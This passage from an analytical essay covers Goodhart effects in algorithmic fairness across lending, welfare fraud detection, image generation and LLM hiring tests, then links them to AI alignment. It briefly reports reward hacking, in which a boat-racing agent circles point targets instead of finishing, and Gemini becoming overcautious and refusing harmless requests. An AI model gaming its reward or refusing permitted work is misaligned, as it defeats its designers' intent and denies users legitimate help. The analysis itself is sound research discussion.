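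Selecting models for small measured gaps produces a true Goodhart effect, in which the measured gap tends to understate the true one. Models chosen without looking at the gap don't have this bias. It is among the easier Goodhart effects to deal with, because measuring the chosen model once on fresh data removes the bias. Repeatedly adjusting the model until it passes on the fresh data would bring the bias back.

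### Equal for each group but not for their intersections

A fairness constraint can hold on new data for every group it covers and still fail for people who belong to two of those groups. Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, compare this to drawing electoral districts so that the totals look fair while the boundaries favour one party.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each combination of group and sex, and must equalise selection rates between groups A and B and between women and men.

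| | Approved before the constraint | Approved after it |
|---|---|---|
| Women in group A | 30 | 30 |
| Men in group A | 50 | 70 |
| Women in group B | 70 | 70 |
| Men in group B | 30 | 30 |

Before the constraint is applied, the lender approves 40% of group A and 50% of group B, and 50% of women and 40% of men. It can bring all four rates to 50% by approving 20 more men in group A. It could also comply by approving 20 fewer women in group B, or by some mixture of the two. Every way of complying that changes only 20 decisions leaves the approval rate for women in group A at 30%.

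The criterion was misspecified, since it required nothing for women in group A. The constraint also removed the two gaps of 10 points that had been a reason to look more closely at the lender's decisions. Yet women in group A are no better off, and their approval rate is now 40 points below that of men in the same group, compared with 20 points before.

The obvious fix is to require equal rates for the intersections too, but the number of intersections grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so a lender with 10,000 applicants would have fewer than ten people in the average combination. Measured rates for groups that small are mostly noise. In the guarantees of Cotter and colleagues, the possible error grows roughly with the square root of the number of constraints, so covering 1,024 groups as reliably as four would take about 256 times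 as much validation data.

Kearns and colleagues instead search for the subgroup with the worst violation. They prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a standard machine learning problem in which one looks for a rule that predicts a label somewhat better than chance. For example, suppose a lender approves half of all applicants. If it approves a sizeable subgroup much more often than everyone else, membership in that subgroup helps predict who gets a loan. An auditor can therefore look for mistreated subgroups by training a model to predict the lender's decisions from protected attributes.

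The equivalence also means that no known method is guaranteed to find such a subgroup quickly in every case. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the search as hard in the worst case but manageable with ordinary machine-learning tools. Kearns and colleagues build the search into training as another two-player game, in which a learner looks for the best classifier and an auditor looks for the subgroup that classifier treats worst.

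According to the same paper, experiments published in 2019 found that common fairness methods, including reweighting the training data and adjusting a model's outputs, often met constraints for single groups while substantially violating them for intersections of those groups. A passing score for single groups is therefore weak evidence about intersections. Showing that the methods caused the violations would also require comparing each model with its unadjusted version.

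### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

An organisation can improve its reported fairness without changing its decisions, by choosing which criteria to report. The lender in the first worked example satisfied equal opportunity but violated demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. An audit report that mentioned only equal opportunity would be accurate but misleading. When base rates differ, several common criteria cannot hold together, so an imperfect system will usually fail at least one test. With enough criteria, groups and cut-offs to choose from, the organisation can often find another test that the system passes.

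This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an analyst may honestly believe that the criterion on which the system does well is the most appropriate one. Where the choice is deliberate, it fits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, because the audited organisation has its own aims and influences what the regulator sees. In either case, optimisation has changed the report but not the system's gaps, so a good score is less informative than the same score on a metric fixed in advance. Regulators can reduce the problem by settling the criteria, groups and data before the results are known and by requiring the organisation to publish every result.

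### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few institutions have published enough about a deployed system to show whether a fairness adjustment still worked on new people. Amsterdam is an exception. The city built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. Guo, Geiger and Braun reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

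The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous applications. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The first version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made significant errors and more weight to such cases among Western applicants. After this change, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the historical data were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

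The city then piloted the model on new applications for three months in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. The model was meant to find more problems with fewer investigations, but the pilot did not show that it would. Amsterdam abandoned the project later that year.

One would expect this reversal if the developers had fitted the correction too closely to old cases. They chose the weights to remove the gap in those cases, so its absence there was weak evidence about new applicants. But the new applicants may also have differed from the people staff had investigated in the past, in which case any model might have developed a new bias. Running the original model on the pilot's applicants would help separate these explanations. The reweighting would be the likelier cause if the original model still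 showed its old bias against non-Western applicants, whereas the change in population would be the likelier cause if that model also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants.

Tests on historical data can also mislead because a deployed system can change the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated algorithms that recommend content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever she has already seen. The measure used to choose among the algorithms underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that scored highest on the measure produced a satisfaction of 986, while the best available algorithm produced 56,539. A measure can therefore correlate well with satisfaction across all the options and still select a very poor one. This is a toy example, and Amsterdam's pilot was probably too short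 for applicants to adapt in a similar way.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google suspended the generation of images of people in Gemini, its AI assistant, after users received historically inaccurate pictures, such as 1940s German soldiers who were black or Asian. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the error in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone asking for a picture of football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

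Variety is a sensible proxy for fair representation when a request leaves a person's ethnicity open, but a bad one when the request specifies a time and place. The proxy was therefore misspecified for historical requests from the start, but the tuning caused the errors by making the model add variety where none belonged. Raghavan's account contains no measurements, so we cannot tell whether milder tuning would have given most of the benefit without the absurd pictures, as a milder penalty does in the lending illustration.

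### Language models that pass the standard tests

A common bias test for language models is to give a model the same question or CV several times, changing only the name or stated group, and compare its answers. The model passes if its answers are the same. Two studies from 2025 found that passing such a test poorly predicts how a model behaves elsewhere.

Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), tested commercial and open models on hiring decisions. In a simple set-up, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the measured bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models consistently favoured black candidates over white ones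 and women over men, even when the CVs did not state race or gender. They apparently inferred these from clues such as a candidate's college.

The experiment varied the prompt but not the amount of training against bias, so it found a gap without establishing the cause. Developers may have trained the models until they passed simple tests, in which case the good scores are a Goodhart effect. The direction of the bias is consistent with training that overcorrected for discrimination against black people and women. But the simple prompts may always have been a poor sample of real hiring decisions, and a model never trained to avoid bias might show as large a gap. Testing the same model before and after training against bias would distinguish these explanations.

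As another remedy, Karvonen and Marks identified the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model ran. This usually reduced the differences to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, including with the realistic prompts. The method makes a model ignore race and gender, which is appropriate for choosing whom to interview but would be a mistake where the difference between groups matters.

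Wang, Phan and colleagues examine cases of that second kind in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). For example, compulsory military registration in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. Wang and colleagues wrote roughly 16,000 questions in eight sets. Some sets concern facts, such as legal differences between groups, and others concern values, such as whether a remark would do more harm to one group than to another. Each set mixes questions where the groups should get different answers with questions where they should not, so a model cannot do well by always or never distinguishing between groups.

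They tested ten models and found that some with almost perfect scores on established bias tests did much worse on these questions. The established tests mostly reward treating groups alike, so a model that ignores group differences can pass them. This misspecification would exist even if nobody trained models to do well on the tests.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence that optimisation can make the problem worse. When they added instructions like those developers use to reduce bias, models became less able to recognise when a difference between groups was relevant. The instructions must have caused the decline, because the models themselves were the same. A developer who used only the established tests would have seen the intended improvement but not the decline.

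## Whether optimising outcomes directly avoids the problem

A regulator who cares about group A's credit scores could stop regulating selection rates and tell banks to raise the scores instead. This requires forecasting how a loan will affect the borrower, and much of the research on outcome targets is about how to do that.

### Maximising the protected group's gain

Liu and colleagues suggest a rule under which the bank raises group A's mean score as much as it can without giving up more than a set amount of profit:

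maximise Δμ_A(τ) subject to U(τ) ≥ U_max − L

U_max is the unconstrained bank's profit and L is the largest loss the regulator will impose. In the five-band illustration, with group A at 18% of applicants, the bank would also lend to the second fifth of group A, where loans help borrowers on average but lose the bank 0.25 units each. It can make all of these loans if L is at least 0.9 units per 100 applicants. Its lending to group B stays the same.

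| Policy | Loans to group A | Mean change, group A | Bank's lost profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20% | +10.5 | 0 |
| Outcome-based rule | 40% | +14.25 | 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% | +11.25 | 9.5 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | −0.75 | 11.7 |

Putting more pressure on the bank does no harm here. If the regulator raised L to 11.7, the bank would still stop at 40%, because loans to the next fifth would lower the group's mean, whereas a heavier penalty on the gap in selection rates pushed the bank well past that point. But the bank stops in the right place only if its outcome curve is accurate. Liu and colleagues accept that the rule's value for regulation depends on the accuracy of the outcome model.

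### Learning the effects from past decisions

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) replaces the formula for a loan's effect with records of a model already in use. To use the paper's algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), the bank needs each past applicant's characteristics and group, the result the model was meant to predict, the model's prediction, and a later measurement of the applicant's condition, such as her savings rate two years after the decision. The bank also needs to know how likely the old model was to make each prediction.

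The bank sets a floor for group A's average condition, such as the average under the old model. ELF then splits the records in two, using one part to find an accurate model that seems likely to meet the floor and the other to test that model. As in Cotter and colleagues' method, the separate data guard against overfitting.

The test has to estimate how people would have fared under a model that nobody has used. ELF does this by importance sampling, which reweights the old records. Suppose the old model approved one kind of applicant 20% of the time, partly at random, and the new one would approve 60%. Each approved applicant then counts three times and each refused applicant counts half. If the old model approved 20 of 100 such applicants, and savings rates rose by 10 points on average for those 20 and did not change for the other 80, the estimate for the new model is 20 × 3 × 10 / 100 =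 6 points, which is the average rise one would expect from approving 60% of them.

ELF returns the new model only if a statistical bound shows, with enough confidence, that group A's average will meet the floor. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Weber and colleagues prove that the probability of ELF returning a model that misses the floor is at most δ, a number the bank chooses, such as 5%. They also prove that, given enough data, ELF will find an acceptable model if one exists.

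The amount of data required depends on the weights. One of the bounds ELF can use, Hoeffding's inequality, assumes only that the weighted measurements lie within a known range. If the range is 1 unit wide, 1,000 records from group A give a margin of error of about 0.04 units at 95% confidence. If large weights widen the range to 5 units, the same margin requires 25,000 records.

The guarantee limits how often ELF returns a model that misses the floor across all datasets, but not the share of returned models that miss it. If δ is 5% and ELF finds a solution in only one dataset out of ten, half of the models it returns could miss the floor.

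Weber and colleagues tested ELF with different amounts of training data and with predictions that had stronger or weaker effects on people's later condition. They report that it can reduce long-term unfairness. Its guarantee assumes that the world has not changed since the bank collected the records, which they acknowledge is a demanding assumption when the outcome takes years to observe. The guarantee also assumes that a decision's effect on one person does not depend on how the model treats everyone else. This excludes labour markets like Coate and Loury's, where a worker's reason to train depends on how employers treat her whole group.

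### When the lender sees only its own borrowers

ELF cannot evaluate a decision that the old model never made. If a bank has never lent to anyone with a score below 600, its records contain nothing about the effects of such loans. A related problem, called selective labels, is that the lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it approves her.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how a lender trying to make two groups equally creditworthy can be misled by comparing only the applicants it approved, since it may have approved similar people from two very different groups. For equal opportunity the comparison is meaningless, because the true positive rate among approved applicants is always 100%.

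The lender can instead predict which of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and include those predictions when it compares the groups. The measured gap in creditworthiness is then

measured gap = true gap + (r_B ε_B − r_A ε_A)

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average amount by which its predictions overstate repayment among those people. Suppose 60% of group B and 50% of group A would repay, a true gap of 10 points. The lender rejects 60% of group A and overstates their chance of repaying by 15 points, but makes no such error about group B. The measured gap is 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 point. If the lender rejected two-thirds of group A, with the same average error, the measured gap would disappear although nobody had become more likely to repay. An algorithm that searches for a small measured gap could find this policy without anyone intending it.

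Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays within a chosen limit if the measured gap and the error term are each no more than half of it. For example, keeping each at or below 2 points guarantees a true gap of at most 4. The lender can estimate its errors about rejected applicants from similar people it approved in the past, so the researchers' algorithm encourages it to approve some people it would otherwise refuse. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm came close to the fairness and performance of a lender that could see everyone's true ability to repay.

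Such experiments can harm borrowers too. In the five-band illustration, a bank that made trial loans to learn how often the third fifth of group A repays would lose 1 unit on each loan, and the borrowers would lose an average of 15 points each. A bank can satisfy demographic parity without making any trial loans.

### Deciding which outcomes count

Even with better data, a regulator still has to choose which outcome to pursue. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) propose that stakeholders first state how much they value each possible outcome. An algorithm then finds the policy with the highest expected value within the budget.

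Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical programme of free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. A client who misses a court date can be arrested and jailed for weeks or months. The researchers used data on 22,283 cases to estimate each client's chance of attending without a ride. They assumed that everyone given a ride would attend and that rides cost $5 per mile.

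A policy that maximises court attendance per dollar spent on rides favours people who live near the court, because their rides cost less. A $10 ride that raises a client's chance of attending by 20 percentage points is a better buy than a $30 ride that raises it by 30. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away, so with a budget of about $80,000, the policy would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

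Officials might accept somewhat lower attendance in return for more equal spending. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues express this as

U = E[r] − Σ_g λ_g |average spending on group g − average spending on everyone|

Here r is the value of what happens to a client, and λ_g is how much the stakeholders mind a gap for group g. If r is 1 when the client attends court and 0 otherwise, setting λ_g to 0.05 makes a gap of $1 as bad as five missed court dates per 100 clients. r can also be higher for people who often encounter the police, since an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail.

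If the effect of the rides is not yet known, the programme can run an experiment to estimate it. In simulations, experiments that adapted to earlier results gave participants better outcomes than a randomised trial did, and often found a good policy sooner.

This method still includes a parity measure, but the stakeholders decide how much attendance they would give up for it. The measure can be a poor one. If rides for Vietnamese clients cost twice as much, equal spending would buy them half as many rides, which may not be the equality anyone wanted. The preferences in the example are hypothetical, so the example does not show whether judges, defenders and clients could agree on λ_g.

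### A simulated lender trained on wealth

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared decision targets with outcome targets in a simulated lending market of 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Starting wealth is based on the Adult census data. Men begin about $13,000 richer on average, but default risk ranges from 5% to 25% in both groups. Repaying a loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth. People apply more often if their group is richer than average or has recently had loans approved, so an early lead tends to grow. When a lender approved everyone, men's wealth grew ten times as fast as women's.

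The lenders are reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which decisions earn the most reward. Each agent's reward combines profit with a fairness term, which depends on either the groups' true positive rates or their average wealth. In most versions, the weight on the fairness term rises while the agent misses its fairness target and falls once it meets it. The table shows results after 3,000 episodes of lending for agents that took the population's response into account.

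| What the fairness term rewards | Profit, compared with the profit-only agent | Final wealth gap | Growth in men's wealth ÷ growth in women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (profit only) | 100% | $1,181,000 | 4.67 |
| A small gap in true positive rates | 99% | $1,087,000 | 3.98 |
| A high true positive rate for the worse-off group | 90% | $208,000 | 1.23 |
| High true positive rates in total | 90% | $535,000 | 1.78 |
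| A small wealth gap, changing weight | 17% | $72,000 | 1.06 |
| A small wealth gap, fixed weight | 65% | $46,500 | 1.05 |
| Wealth for the poorer group | 17% | $3,082,000 | 0.10 |
| Total wealth | 63% | $1,956,000 | 0.14 |

The agent trained to keep true positive rates equal met its target early. The weight on fairness fell to its minimum within 40 episodes, and the agent then behaved much like the profit-only one. Men went on to file four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans. This did not violate equal opportunity, which covers only people who apply. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan under the three agents trained on true positive rates, compared with 1% or less under the two agents trained to keep the wealth gap small.

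Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires a target based on outcomes, and that this target reduces the lender's profit by only about a third. They got that figure using a fixed weight for the target. The agent lost 83% of the profit when they used a changing weight, as they did for every other fairness target. They did not give the equal opportunity agents a fixed weight, so the comparison is uneven.

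Rewarding wealth did not always help either. The agents rewarded for the poorer group's wealth or for total wealth produced larger gaps than the profit-only agent did. In both cases women overtook men and then applied more and more often, and neither reward penalised their lead.

The simulator also assumes that a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so a loan can never hurt her. This removes the danger that Liu and colleagues identified, which is that lending harms people who go on to default. Palit and colleagues say that their equal opportunity agent reproduces the delayed impact in Liu and colleagues' work, but its fault was lending too little to women. Real defaults can be expensive for borrowers. For the riskiest applicants, who repay 75% of the time, a loan would lower expected wealth if each default cost the borrower more than about half the value of the loan.

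One would also expect an agent trained to close the wealth gap to do well on that measure. A lender that refused everyone would do better on it than every agent in the table, because the gap would stay at its initial $13,000. The share of people who never received a loan is a more independent test, and the agents trained to close the gap did well on it. But in a world where loans cannot hurt anyone, there is little reason to refuse people for their own good.

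The exact gaps are uncertain. Palit and colleagues calculated them from the average of ten runs, so leads for men in some runs cancelled leads for women in others. For the agent with the changing weight, the average gap within a run was $252,000, compared with the $72,000 in the table. When they doubled the strength of the population's response, this within-run gap rose to about $1.2 million and varied widely between runs. A standard learning method that did not model the population's response also nearly closed the gap, to $8,000, and kept 70% of the profit. This weakens their claim that the agent must anticipate how people will react.

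### What equal outcomes cost

A lender can close an outcome gap by refusing everyone, so it matters how much profitable lending an outcome target rules out. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a bank that must keep the difference between two groups' mean scores below a cap. The paper defines the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that the bank could lose because of the cap in any population.

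Over a single round, this price approaches 100% as the cap approaches zero, even if the two groups are almost identical. Suppose 1% of group B repay reliably and everyone else in both groups is too risky to lend to. All of the bank's profit comes from that 1%, and each repaid loan raises group B's mean. If the cap equals the existing gap, the bank has to stop lending. Nobody in group A gains, so this is levelling down again, this time from requiring equal outcomes instead of equal rates.

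Over many rounds of lending, the loss of profit can be close to zero. Jabbari and Wang consider policies that lend to anyone whose score is likely to rise, including people on whom the bank loses money at first. As these people repay, their scores climb towards the maximum and loans to them become profitable. The early losses matter less as the number of rounds grows. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, such a policy reduced the gap between the groups and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit.

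The proofs rest on strong assumptions. In one version, borrowers must have a very small risk of default, and each success must cut that risk by at least two-thirds. The simulation did not satisfy the second condition, which suggests that the result holds more widely than the proof shows. The cap must also be loose enough to allow for people whom loans would hurt. The bank never lends to them, so their scores never improve. The low long-run price therefore excludes the cost of helping the people furthest from being creditworthy.

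### Outcomes are proxies too

The main objection to all these methods is that the chosen outcome is another proxy. A credit score forecasts repayment rather than measuring how well someone's life is going. A family can raise its savings rate by going without medicine. A bank told to raise group A's mean score could offer tiny, safe loans to members who have no use for them and refuse members who need a loan to buy a car for work. Optimising the score would then make it a worse indicator of welfare, which is an adversarial Goodhart effect.

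An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses, which Jabbari and Wang concede about their own measure. In the five-band illustration, Liu and colleagues' rule would have the lender refuse the third fifth of group A because loans would lower their scores on average. But 60% of them would repay and gain 75 points, and many might prefer to take the risk. Someone who believes that applicants are owed equal treatment will not be satisfied by a forecast that refusal is good for those refused.

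There is no sharp line between a decision and an outcome. Schwöbel and Remmers classify demographic parity and equal opportunity as outcome-based criteria, because they concern who ends up with the job or the loan. A loan can lead to a better credit score, which can lead to a mortgage and a house. Each later outcome is closer to what people care about, but takes longer to observe and depends more on things the bank does not control. The questions about construct validity that apply to a hospital's cost label apply at every step.

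A defender of outcome targets can reply that mistakes made with them are easier to discover. Suppose a regulator forecasts that new loans will raise group A's mean score by 14 points. If the score falls, the regulator knows the forecast was wrong and can correct it. A regulator who checks only selection rates would miss the fall. The defender is assuming that someone other than the bank will keep measuring the outcome.

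The five-band illustration also shows how much damage a wrong forecast does. The table below gives the true changes in group A's mean score under Liu and colleagues' rule. In every case, the rule is applied using the bank's own estimates of repayment and the assumption that a default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points.

| Error | Unconstrained | Outcome-based rule | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
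| None | +10.5 | +14.25 | −0.75 |
| A default really costs 75 points | +12 | +19.5 | +19.5 |
| A default really costs 300 points | +7.5 | +3.75 | −41.25 |
| The bank mistakes each fifth of group A for the next one down | 0 | +10.5 | +11.25 |
| The bank mistakes each fifth of group A for the one two places down | 0 | 0 | +14.25 |

If a default lowers a borrower's score by 300 points, the outcome-based rule causes relative harm, but does far less damage than demographic parity. The ranking reverses when the bank underrates group A, because the outcome-based rule depends on the bank's estimates and carries over their error. Demographic parity offsets the underlending, and with the larger error it happens to produce the best possible result.

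An outcome target is safer than a parity target when an independent body can measure the outcome fairly soon for both approved and refused applicants, and when past decisions varied enough to estimate their effects. A health system might meet these conditions, since it can check within a year or two how patients fared with and without extra care. Parity is safer when the outcome takes decades to appear, or when the only forecasts come from an institution that has long misjudged the group.

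The form of the outcome target also matters. A bank can satisfy a cap on the gap between groups by lending to nobody. A floor under group A's average, like the one in ELF, rules this out if it is higher than the group's average would be without loans. Weber and colleagues show how to enforce such a floor together with a criterion like equal opportunity. Enforcing both could guard against some errors in the outcome model, but they have not tested the combination.

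## Whether the lessons carry over to AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want. Designers usually express what they want as a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and training searches for behaviour that scores well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call a system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. This is reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well on its stated reward in ways its designers did not intend.

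By that definition, a bank that satisfies demographic parity by lowering group A's credit scores is misaligned too, at least if the regulator wanted to help group A. But the definition is so broad that the bank and an AI system can both fit it without having much in common. Lessons from lending carry over only if the harm arises in the same way in both, or if findings about lending help predict how an AI system will go wrong. Whether alignment researchers have used those findings is a separate question, because they may have overlooked useful lessons or adopted mistaken ones.

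### Early claims of common ground

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract, and they regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. An employer cannot write a contract that covers every situation, because nobody can foresee them all, some terms cost too much to draft, and a court could not verify whether others had been met. Designers face similar limits when they write reward functions.

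They describe unfairness and bias in machine learning as "fundamentally alignment problems", and cite the papers by Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues. They return to the subject once, suggesting that an algorithm that helps decide who gets a job may need much more information about how people judge such decisions. They do not analyse any fairness criterion.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's discussion of incentives, which they take from economics, is more useful here. In 1991 Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom argued that a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect skills the tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a designer should sometimes reward a measurable goal less strongly than she could, to avoid crowding out goals she cannot measure. In the five-band lending illustration,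 group A did best under a moderate penalty on the gap in selection rates and worst under a heavy one. A reader of Holmstrom and Milgrom could have anticipated this without any research on fairness.

Other researchers have called for cooperation between people who study present harms and people who study future risks. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that it is a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. Their abstract mentions algorithmic bias only as an example of an immediate challenge. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, recommends technical research that would make both present and future systems safer. *Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, a legal term for an agreement on what to do among people who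 disagree about the reasons. For instance, a fairness researcher and a safety researcher could both support independent audits, even if nothing in Liu and colleagues' model applied to any other kind of system.

Thomas and Uminsky argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020) that Goodhart's law matters more as AI spreads, because training a neural network means minimising a numerical loss, which makes a measure the target by definition. The paper expands Thomas's 2019 blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*. Most of the paper's cases involve people as well as algorithms. For example, when England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff or left patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in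 a survey said they had been.

Thomas and Uminsky come closest to discussing a fairness criterion when they call the rate at which a technology company hires people from under-represented groups "a very limited data point". They would also look at promotion, retention and harassment. They distinguish their subject from reward hacking, a term that usually refers to what an algorithm does by itself. A bank that adjusts its lending to satisfy a regulator is closer to the English hospitals than to the boat-racing program.

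### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The most direct argument that the mechanism is the same is that both kinds of objective omit outcomes that matter. A regulator who requires equal selection rates leaves out credit scores, just as a designer who rewards points leaves out whether the race is finished. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about such omissions.

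In the model, the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Her resources are limited, which is represented by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so she cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value b_i. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

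Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers' proxy in this example is the sum of revenue and engagement quality only. The table shows one possible path, with illustrative starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

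| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement, but then it does more harm than good. How bad the end state is depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which utility ends up below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, the condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

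The unconstrained bank in the lending illustration does not fit this model. Its objective omits group A's credit scores, yet it raises the group's mean score by 10.5 points. The loans most likely to raise a score are also the most profitable, so group A's scores do not compete with profit for a limited resource. Even under demographic parity, the group's mean score falls by only 0.75 points. The bank could have lowered it by 36 points by lending only to the group's bottom three fifths, but those loans lose money.

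The theorem therefore doesn't explain the harm to group A. In the recommendation example, each attribute added to the proxy raises final utility, from 10 with one attribute to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. In the lending illustration, a regulator adds the gap in selection rates to an objective that previously contained only profit, and group A ends up worse off. The results differ because more revenue is good in itself in the recommendation example, whereas a smaller gap is only a sign of what the regulator wants for group A.

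### When a proxy deserves the blame

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) agrees that pursuing a fixed proxy usually goes wrong eventually, but thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition gives the wrong explanation. Suppose people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, whose total falls from 6 to 4.25, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. The condition holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell whether pursuing the proxy will leave people worse off than before.

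The condition also excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth objects that a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces the condition with one he calls Actual Balance, which holds when the present world contains some of an omitted attribute and losing all of it would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. For example, if a university department counts publications and its papers currently have some significance, no number of worthless papers would make up for losing that significance.

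When Actual Balance holds and the robot's path settles on a final state, that state is worse than the starting point. This result concerns the long run, and Neth accepts that a proxy may improve things for a while. He also accepts that proxies help people make decisions when the real goal is too complicated to measure. He criticises maximising a proxy, which an auditor does not do when using a fairness gap as a warning sign.

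Neth distinguishes proxies that include some of the things we value from proxies that merely correlate with them. For someone who wants to raise group A's welfare, the gap in selection rates merely correlates with what they value. The result about omitted attributes can apply to such a proxy if a higher score is always better, but the gap cannot fall below zero, so the pressure to reduce it ends once it is closed. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) responds to Neth's point that the original model covers too few kinds of proxy, and gives a condition under which a proxy can be catastrophic even if it depends on every attribute.

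Both fields have the useful idea that the loss from a proxy depends on what it is compared with. Neth measures the loss against the best achievable result and against the status quo. In the lending illustration, the best possible mean change for group A is +14.25 points and parity gives −0.75, a loss of 15 points. The loss against the status quo depends on what the bank was doing before. If it was lending without a constraint, group A loses 11.25 points, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. If it was not lending, group A loses 0.75 points, which they call active harm. Developers who add a safety penalty to a reward similarly need to compare the resulting system with having no system and with a system trained without the penalty, because it might be better than the first but worse than the second.

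### Training past the best point

Omission is one way to get a curve that rises and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for such curves in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Palit and colleagues used for their simulated lenders. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward rises fastest. The smaller the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, the better the proxy.

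Suppose a robot has six hours a day for deliveries. A quick delivery takes one hour and a careful one takes two. The owner values a careful delivery three times as much as a quick one, but the proxy counts them equally.

| | Quick | Careful | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When the day is full | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| End of training | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

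Training first adds both kinds of delivery equally, because the proxy rises fastest that way. Once the day is full, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing careful deliveries with quick ones, and each replacement lowers the true reward. The proxy's formula and its angle to the true reward, about 27 degrees, have not changed. The true reward falls because training has reached the boundary set by the full day and turned in a direction that raises only the proxy.

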